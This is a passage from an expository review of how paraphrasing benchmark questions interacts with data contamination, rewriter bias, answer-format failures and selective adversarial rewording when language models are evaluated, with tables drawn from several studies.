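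The results are weak evidence about current large models, for which both the size and the cause of the falls could differ. The two models ran in a compressed form and had to answer within 32 tokens, which left no room to reason first. In experiments by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, reasoning made models much less sensitive to irrelevant text, so the scores of models that can reason may fall less when the wording changes. But larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, which may make their scores fall further.

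### Training on reworded test questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that new wording does not necessarily block recall. They had a strong model reword test questions until a standard contamination check no longer detected them, then trained small models on the reworded copies and tested them on the originals. In one GSM8K question, a woman's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day" and she eats three for breakfast. In the reworded copy, they "produce 16 eggs each day" and she consumes three for her morning meal.

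| Model with 13 billion parameters | Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| CodeLlama | HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |

A model that had memorised the exact test questions would score 100%, so training on the reworded copies gave about 70% of the possible gain on MMLU and HumanEval, and 93% on GSM8K. If most of the gain remains when the training copy is reworded, much of it may also remain when the test is reworded. The experiment exaggerates ordinary contamination, because the Llama 2 models trained on the MMLU copies 16 times, whereas ordinary training might include a reworded question once among trillions of words.

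The standard check at the time, *n*-gram overlap, looks for runs of consecutive words that appear in both the training data and the test. A search for shared runs of ten words found none of the reworded copies. Yang and colleagues instead proposed finding the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, then having GPT-4 judge whether any of them is the same question. This method scored 0.94 to 0.97 on reworded MMLU questions, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

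The method also found likely copies of test problems in public training data. A dataset of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model contained matches for 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The MATH benchmark's test set overlapped with its training set. One test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many are divisible by 11. But not every match is a leak. One matched HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*, a standard exercise that anyone might write independently.

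*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports the same problem in newer training data. The data for Olmo 3, an openly documented model, contained many questions with the same meaning as test questions, although the developers had tried hard to remove duplicates. Training on such duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, by up to 22 points. Accuracy on a control benchmark did not change, so the model had not become better at reasoning in general. Training on duplicates of MBPP questions also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, so memorising a test cannot always be clearly separated from learning a skill.

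The training data of most models is secret, so researchers look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. One well-known test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this test cannot detect questions that entered the training data as paraphrases or one at a time. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces CoDeC, a detector that gives nearly 100% to datasets that were in the training data, but as much as 60% to some that were not but resemble it. A moderately high score could therefore mean that the training data contained reworded test questions or merely similar material.

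### Rewording the test for a contaminated model

*CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) ran the experiment in the other direction. It trained Llama 2 7B on test questions in their original wording, then reworded the questions to see whether the score would return to that of a model that had not seen them. The benchmarks included AG News, where the model has to identify the topic of a news article, and MNLI and RTE, where it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

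| Benchmark | Trained on the test, original wording | Trained on the test, reworded | Not trained on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 54.0% | 51.3% | 31.7% |
| MNLI | 99.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| RTE | 99.3% | 67.9% | 80.5% |

On MNLI, rewording the test removed almost all of the contaminated model's advantage. On AG News, it removed only 2.7 points of a 22-point advantage, so the contaminated model still looked far better than it was. On RTE, it lowered the score to 12.6 points below that of the model that had not seen the test. Memorisation can't explain the fall below that model's score. In RTE, a small change in either sentence can reverse the correct answer, so the rewording probably changed the correct answers to some questions.

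The size of the drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much contamination inflated a score. A researcher who saw only the original and reworded scores would conclude that AG News was barely contaminated and that RTE was the most contaminated of the three, when the real advantage from contamination was 22.3 points on AG News and 18.8 on RTE.

### Comparison with other models

If a reworded benchmark is harder, all models should lose points on it, but a contaminated model should lose more than the rest. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) builds a statistical test on this idea. It runs about 20 reference models on both versions and fits a curve that predicts the original score from the reworded one. In its illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison version and 72% on the original, where the curve predicts 37%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

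The comparison version can be a set of paraphrases or a set of new questions of the same kind. To compare the two, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained small models on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure how much this truly inflated their scores. With paraphrases, the test detected contamination in 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. With new questions, it detected contamination in 98% of all 61 models, 15 of which had trained on reworded copies. On GSM8K, the estimated inflation was about 2.3 times as large with new questions as with paraphrases. The models that the paraphrase test missed on GSM8K had mostly trained on reworded copies or seen the data only once, which are the more realistic cases.

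The results for public models follow the same pattern. When each reference model was tested against the others, paraphrases revealed no contamination, but new questions gave five significant results, with scores inflated by 3 to 8 points. For example, Llama 3 70B scored an estimated 7.6 points too high on the harder ARC questions.

The method can't detect contamination that all the reference models share, because that contamination is built into the curve. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions, and some may have come with wrong answers. Those errors affect every model's score, so the curve corrects for much of their effect. The same correction would help in the school science experiment above, where drops of 6 to 10 points could be typical of any model given those rewrites.

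### Hiding where a task came from

*MLE-bench* (2024) was an early test of AI agents on reworded task descriptions. Its tasks are 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a dataset. Winners often publish their methods, so an agent might recognise a competition and copy a known solution. The researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any unnecessary text. The agent, which used GPT-4o, won medals in 8.5% of competitions with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

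The researchers conclude that contamination had little effect but do not rule out subtler forms. The published error margins imply a 95% interval of roughly −2.4 to +2.2 points for the change in medal rate, which is consistent with the agent losing more than a quarter of its medals. The researchers rewrote only the descriptions, so an agent might still have recognised a competition from its data. GPT-4o also won medals less than 10% of the time, which leaves little success for memorisation to explain. The better agent in the study, which used o1-preview and won medals in 16.9% of competitions, was not tested on the rewritten version.

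The researchers also measured the probability that GPT-4o's underlying model assigned to the text of each competition page and its five most popular discussion posts, as a sign of whether the model had seen them in training. This probability did not correlate with the agent's results.

Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *TLA+-Bench*, prepared a similar test but have not yet run it. TLA+ is a formal language for describing how a computer system should behave, and a program called a model checker can test these descriptions automatically. Each task in the benchmark has two kinds of task description. One uses the names from the reference solution, and the other hides them and states only what the system should do. A model that relies on memorised names should do worse on the second kind. They have evaluated models only on the first, so they do not claim that their scores are free of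 contamination. They also ask whether the model checker's exact verdicts could be a more reliable measure where paraphrasing fails to remove contamination. An exact verdict can show that a solution is correct, but not whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

The planned comparison would need another control. The model checker requires certain names, and 64% of the failures by the three strongest models came from well-formed solutions that didn't match them. In one task, a model described a 12-hour clock correctly but added a named constant that the checker's settings did not define. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 the required names raised its score from 16% to 26%. Hiding the names would probably cause more such mismatches, so the score could fall even if the model had memorised nothing. Supplying the list of required names with both descriptions would remove most of that problem.

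### The comparison that would separate the two

A more informative experiment would reword two sets of problems, one published before the model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends) and one published after. The model can't have memorised the newer problems, so any drop in its score on those measures the effect of rewording itself. The scores below are invented to illustrate this.

| Problems | Original wording | Reworded | Fall |
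|---|---|---|---|
| Published before the cutoff | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Published after the cutoff | 62% | 56% | 6 points |

Rewording lowers the score by 6 points even when there is nothing to recall. The other 4 points of the drop are an estimate of how much the model gained from recognising the original wording. After rewording, the model still scores 4 points higher on the older problems. Those problems may be easier, or the model may remember something that survives a change of words, and the experiment doesn't show which.

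The estimate is fair only if the rewriter paraphrases both sets equally well and the problems are of the same kind. It also needs a lot of data, because it subtracts one uncertain difference from another. If 15% of answers flip, detecting a 4-point effect takes about 1,500 problems in each set. The design would also suit plain-language versions, since the drop on the newer problems would show how much removing technical terms lowers scores, without any effect from memorised test questions.

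No study appears to have run the full comparison. The experiment with contaminated models by Dekoninck and colleagues comes closest, because the uncontaminated half of the benchmark serves as the newer problems. Several benchmarks compare older and newer problems without rewording either, so they don't correct for differences in difficulty.

*DSEffi-Bench* (2026) divides 1,000 data-science tasks by whether the underlying question appeared online before June 2024. Scores on the newer tasks were only 3.5% lower on average, but there are just 96 of them. Some of the models, such as GPT-5.4, probably also have training cutoffs after June 2024, so they may have seen the newer questions too. *LongSocialBench* (2026) found no consistent advantage for older discussions, but its older discussions come from Stack Exchange and its newer ones from Hacker News, and the two websites have different kinds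 of conversation.

Even a large difference between old and new problems can have a cause other than memorisation. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating in programming contests fell by nearly 600 points within a few rounds, to about 1,400. The paper suggests that the organisers had started to write problems that exploit the weaknesses of language models, to stop contestants from using them to cheat, though contamination of the earlier rounds could also produce such a fall. Rewording both the older and the newer problems would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that had relied on the familiar text should lose more on the older ones.

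## How the rewriting model can shift the result

A rewrite can keep the original's meaning and still be easier or harder to answer. For example, an invented word problem might read *Mia had 20 pens left after she gave 4 to Tom. She had bought them in 3 equal boxes. How many were in a box?* The rewriter might produce *Mia bought 3 boxes, each with the same number of pens. She gave 4 pens to Tom and had 20 left. How many pens were in each box?* The answer to both is 8, so the rewrite would pass a check for changed meaning. But it presents the events in the order they happened, which may help a weak model. If the rewriter does this throughout a benchmark, the change in score reflects its tendency to put events in order as well as the tested model's sensitivity to wording.

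### Clearer and better-ordered problems

*Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early source for the idea that models answer better after rephrasing a question. One of its example questions is whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month. She was born in August, the eighth month, but GPT-4 sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. Deng and colleagues told GPT-4 to rephrase and expand each question and then respond. Its average accuracy on ten tasks rose from 65.0% to 89.8%. On the task of joining the last letters of four names, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 86.8%. On a set of common-sense questions that were already clear, it rose by only 1.4 points.

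These gains overstate the effect of rewording. GPT-4 wrote the new question just before its answer, so it could also work through the problem as it wrote, which probably explains much of the gain on the letter task. The instruction to "expand" can also lead it to add detail, which a paraphrase must not do.

Zhang and colleagues separated rewording from reasoning better, because they had their rewrites ready before the test and gave the same instruction to reason step by step with every wording. Eight models answered 1,064 problems from eight benchmarks of mathematics, logic and programming, once in the original wording and once in each rewrite. Each problem had one decomposition, which spelled out the intermediate goals, three levels of concept reduction, with less incidental detail, and at least one typed reformulation, which turned the problem into a different kind of question.

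| Model | Original wording | Decomposition | Best version, picked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43.7% | 63.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63.4% | 64.4% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Flash | 58.4% | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 62.8% | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.5% | 60.8% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.6% | 60.9% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5% | 48.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 58.8% | 82.1% |
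| Average | 56.0% | 60.5% | 83.6% |

The last column counts a problem as solved if the model solved it in the original wording or in any rewrite. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 27.6-point gain this produces. The decomposition column is an ordinary score because it uses only one version of each problem. On average, it is 4.5 points above the original, or 2.4 points above when GPT-4o mini is excluded.

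GPT-4o mini gained 19.3 points from decomposition, three times the next largest gain, and its score with the original wording may be too low. On another 1,064 problems from the same benchmarks, it solved 58.5% in the original wording, 14.8 points more than on the first set. The other seven models scored an average of 4.5 points higher on the second set than on the first. A fault in the set-up, for example in how the scoring program read its answers, may have lowered GPT-4o mini's score on the first set, and some rewrites may have avoided the fault.

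### Why nobody could obtain the best score

Picking the best version of each problem requires the answer key, which shows which version led to the right answer. Like BenchDrift's best accuracy, this method also rewards luck. A model that guessed at random on six versions of a logic problem with two possible answers would be right at least once 98% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to test how much of the gain comes from extra attempts. Every row after the first counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

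| What GPT-4o mini received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one try | 43.7% |
| Original wording, three tries | 50.3% |
| Original wording, six tries | 54.8% |
| Original wording and five free paraphrases, one try each | 60.3% |
| Original wording and a fixed set of the three kinds of rewrite | 76.0% |
| Original wording and all available rewrites | 80.7% |

The free paraphrases had no required structure, so they are the closest match to an ordinary paraphrase set. Adding five of them raised the score by 16.6 points, but six tries at the original wording raised it by 11.1 points, so about two thirds of the apparent benefit can be had without rewording. Used alone, the free paraphrases produced more varied attempts but did worse than the original wording.

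The structured rewrites reached 76.0%, 21.2 points above six tries at the original. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that structure helps beyond extra attempts and free rewording. That is probably true to some extent, but they ran the control only on the model with the doubtful starting score. Very different texts also lead to more varied guesses than six tries at one text, so the best-version score is more likely to include a lucky answer.

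Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, show how much the result can depend on using the answer key to choose paraphrases. They tested small models on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the text of each option. When they replaced only the correct option with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the easy ARC science questions rose by about 8 points. When they replaced only the wrong options this way, it fell by about 12 points. When they replaced every option, which requires no answer key, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.5%.

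Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a person could gain in practice from rewording problems. They had GPT-4o choose the wording of each problem in the second set before any model had answered it, either without guidance or with a table showing which kinds of rewrite had worked for which types of problem in the first set. They compared these choices with random ones. Each method reworded fewer than a fifth of the problems and left the rest unchanged.

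| Method | Score on all problems | Change on the rewritten problems, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording throughout | 61.7% | – |
| GPT-4o without guidance | 60.0% | −5.6 |
| Random choice | 61.4% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o with the table | 63.8% | +11.0 |

The attainable gain was therefore about 2 points, not 27.6. Rewriting without guidance turned 13.0% of originally correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 1.3% when GPT-4o had the table.

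The figures for unguided rewriting are not fully consistent. Llama 3.1 8B reportedly lost 1.0 point on the rewritten fifth of the problems but 6.7 points overall, even though the other problems had not changed. The true loss on the rewritten problems may be larger than 5.6 points.

### Hints at the method

A rewriter can also reveal part of the solution without changing the answer. For example, a programming problem might ask how many pairs of numbers in a list add up to 100, and a rewrite might ask the model to *count, for each number, how many earlier numbers would bring the total to 100*. The new wording describes a fast method, so a model that would have compared every pair and run out of time can now pass.

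Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o mini had to add a tuple (a fixed sequence of values) to a list in Python. The original wording was a command, and the model changed the existing list and failed the test. Typed reformulation turned the command into a question about what the list should look like afterwards, and the model returned a new list and passed. The rewrite seems to have helped by making the specification clearer about what the test would check.

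In another case, GPT-4o mini wrongly classified a logical argument as valid. After concept reduction restated the premises in symbols, the model's answer identified the gap in the argument. The rewriter had already done part of the task by translating the sentences into symbols.

The effect of structure depends on the kind of problem. On classification problems, decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 points, while typed reformulation lowered it by 23.6 points. Concept reduction raised accuracy by 33.7 points on problems that require an explanation, though this figure is for the best of its three levels. A rewriter that tends to list steps could therefore raise scores in one subject and lower them in another, and the average might barely change.

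Plain-language versions are especially likely to give away part of the solution, because the rewriter has to explain each technical term it replaces, and the explanation may contain the idea that the solver needs. For example, a model that has forgotten the definition of "chromatic number" can learn what to compute from a version that uses the phrase *the fewest colours that keep joined points different*. A higher score on such a version could mean that the model has the skill but doesn't know the term. That is useful to know, but the score no longer measures the same knowledge as a score on the original.

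### Longer text

Rewriters differ in how much they write. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) used two kinds of rewriter to produce terse and wordy versions of written reasoning. One was the model under test, and the other was Qwen3-32B, which rewrote reasoning for all the models. Qwen3-32B's typical wordy version was 17% to 45% longer than the tested model's own, depending on the benchmark. In 18 of 52 comparisons, wordy reasoning appeared to help with one rewriter and to harm with the other.

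That experiment reworded reasoning, but a set of paraphrased task descriptions has the same weakness. If a plain-language version is twice as long as the original and the score falls, the added length is as plausible a cause as the vocabulary. In BenchDrift, greater length went with more broken answers. A paraphrase as long as the plain-language version but at the original's language level would help to separate the two causes.

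### Right answers in the wrong form

Many benchmarks read the model's answer with a program that expects a certain form. Suppose a question asks whether one sentence follows from another and tells the model to reply only with "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". If the rewriter turns this into a friendly request that mentions the three words in passing, the model may reply *Yes, the second sentence has to be true if the first one is*. This reply is correct but contains none of the three labels, so the program marks it wrong.

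Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, measured how often models depart from the requested answer format. They wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and tested five compact models from 2025 with randomness switched off. When the original request asked for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the replies to the variants contained the correct label anywhere. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% or so as drifting away from the set of allowed answers. The type of task predicted this drift better than the choice of model did.

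The 78% probably includes some ordinary mistakes, not only correct answers that the program wrongly rejected. The two shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for replies that gave an allowed but wrong label. The figure also needs to be compared with the same models' replies to the original wording, because small models sometimes ignore format instructions whatever the wording. Still, even a tenth of that rate would lower scores by several points in a paraphrase study that relied on exact matching.

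### Rewording that hurts one model more than others

If a rewriter lowered every model's score by the same amount, their ranking would not change. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, tried instead to lower one model's score without changing the others'. They used 285 MMLU questions and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An automatic method replaced words in each question, one at a time, until the targeted model answered incorrectly. The table shows the changes in score, in percentage points.

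| Model under attack | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −12 | −6 | −5 |
| Qwen2 7B | −8 | −22 | −9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6 | −5 | −16 |

Qwen2 7B scored 74% on the original questions and Llama 3.1 8B scored 69%. After the attack on Qwen2, Llama scored 60% and Qwen2 scored 52%. Dubrovsky and colleagues then accepted a change only if the other two models still answered correctly. With this rule, an attack on Mistral lowered its score by 13 points, while Qwen2's score did not change and Llama's rose by 2 points.

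Some of these drops may come from answers in the wrong format. Each model could write only one token, and any reply without a valid letter counted as wrong. The attack could also edit the instructions, and in some cases it changed the cue "Answer:" to "note", which might lead a model to start a sentence instead of giving a letter.

An experiment with whole paraphrases is closer to ordinary practice. A language model proposed several rewordings of each question, and the researchers kept those that best made Qwen2.5 7B fail without affecting the other models. Qwen2.5 lost 6 points, but Mistral lost 4 and Llama 5, so the effect was hardly selective. The researchers then trained the rewriter to prefer rewordings that had worked. After two rounds, Qwen2.5 had lost 9 points, Mistral 1 and Llama 4. They could also raise Qwen2.5's score by 5 points, but Llama then lost 16.

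A rewriter without a target is therefore unlikely to single out one model by much. The difference comes from selecting rewrites by how models perform on them, which researchers can do without meaning to. If a rewriter continues until a panel of models fails, as in the work of Sayeedi and colleagues, the final wordings target the panel's weaknesses, so models outside it could look stronger than they are. The experiments by Dubrovsky and colleagues are small, with each question worth about a third of a point, and current large models may be harder to separate in this way.

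### Text from a model's own family

Researchers often suspect that a model does better on text from its own developer's models because the style resembles its training data. Familiar phrasing can matter. Janeiro and colleagues trained two English models with 1 billion parameters on the same documents, but translated the text into Spanish and back for one of them, so the two models read almost the same facts in different words. On the easy ARC questions, the model trained on the original text scored 72.3% and the other scored 70.0%. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a passage, the gap was 4.4 points. When every answer option got its most probable wording, the gap on ARC shrank to 0.1 points, and on HellaSwag the model trained on the translated text led by 1.3 points.

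Their finding concerns answer options and a scoring method based on probabilities, so it does not apply directly to reworded questions and written replies. It does suggest a risk for plain-language versions, because the models tended to prefer established names to descriptions, for example "Streak test" to "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". If a plain-language version replaces the name with a description only in the correct option, the score can fall for that reason alone.

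*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a model gains from its own rewriting. Each of seven models paraphrased a human-written benchmark, keeping the human reference answers, and then answered it. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models. When models answered their own paraphrases, this adjusted score rose by an average of 0.021 on mathematics and 0.006 on language understanding. If the group's average score is 60%, these gains equal about 1.3 and 0.4 percentage points. The paper gives no error margins for these averages, so the true advantage could be zero.

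The biases were much larger when a model also wrote the answers, because it tended to repeat its own mistakes. A paraphrase set that keeps the original answer key avoids these larger biases.

A translation study supports this. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts that all three then translated, and an independent program scored the translations. When the texts were in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, each model tended to rank higher on its own texts. The advantage nearly vanished for English texts, where the three models used an equally varied vocabulary. In the other languages, each model kept repeating its own phrases.

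Other translation studies did not find that models translate their own rewrites better. *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) used Tower-Instruct both to simplify texts and to translate them. The researchers expected this pairing to work best, but Tower-Instruct found rewrites by Llama models easier to translate, though its own rewrites kept the meaning better. In *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026), rewriting by Gemma models brought no consistent gain to Gemma translators.

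Deng and colleagues found that a rewriter's skill can matter more than its model family. Vicuna, a much weaker model than GPT-4, scored 3.6 to 5.0 points higher on five tasks with GPT-4's rephrased questions than with its own. A strong rewriter may therefore help the weakest models most and so narrow the differences that the benchmark was meant to show.

These experiments suggest that, in English, a model gains at most a point or two when the rewriting model is from its own family. None of them tested plain-language versions, and the question-answering experiments used models from 2023 to 2025. Family matters more when a model judges the replies. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

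### Safeguards

Using several rewriters is the best protection against the biases of any one of them. Yuan and colleagues assigned each question at random to one of several models. This lowered the total bias on their model-written mathematics benchmark from 0.121 to 0.107, but hardly changed it for common-sense questions. Mixing rewriters makes each one's effect on the score smaller but also harder to see. If each rewriter produces a complete copy of the benchmark, researchers can compare their effects. For example, if two rewriters lower a score by 2 points and a third lowers it by 9, researchers can read the third one's texts. At least one rewriter should come from a model family that is not being tested.

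Different rewriting models may still share a habit, such as putting facts in order, so people should write some of the paraphrases. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how original a model's ideas for alien creatures are, uses five paraphrases of its prompt that the researchers wrote. They avoided "extraterrestrial", which might push a model toward more unusual ideas, and "animal", which would narrow its choices. An automatic check for changed meaning would probably accept both words.

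For a benchmark of many problems, people could reword a random subset of perhaps 100. If the outcome differs between the human and machine wordings on a tenth of them, the smallest detectable difference is about 9 points, which is enough to detect a large bias from the rewriter but not a slight one. The people rewording the problems should not see the solutions, for the same reason that Zhang and colleagues withheld the answers from their rewriter.

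Repeated runs of the original wording show how much results vary without a rewriter. A study that reports the best or worst of six wordings should also report the best or worst of six runs of the original, as in the control on GPT-4o mini. For comparisons of averages, the repeats provide the noise floor. The repeats need the model's usual randomness, because without it all six runs would normally be the same.

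Format failures are the easiest to prevent. Researchers can withhold the answer-format instruction from the rewriter and attach it unchanged to every version. They can also count replies with no readable answer separately from wrong answers. In the invented example with 100 tasks, the model lost 12 tasks and gained 7, so its score fell by 5 points. If a person read the 12 failed replies and found that 4 gave the right answer in an unexpected form, the fall would shrink to 1 point. The same person would also have to read the failed replies to the original wording, since correcting only the replies to the paraphrases would bias the comparison in their favor.
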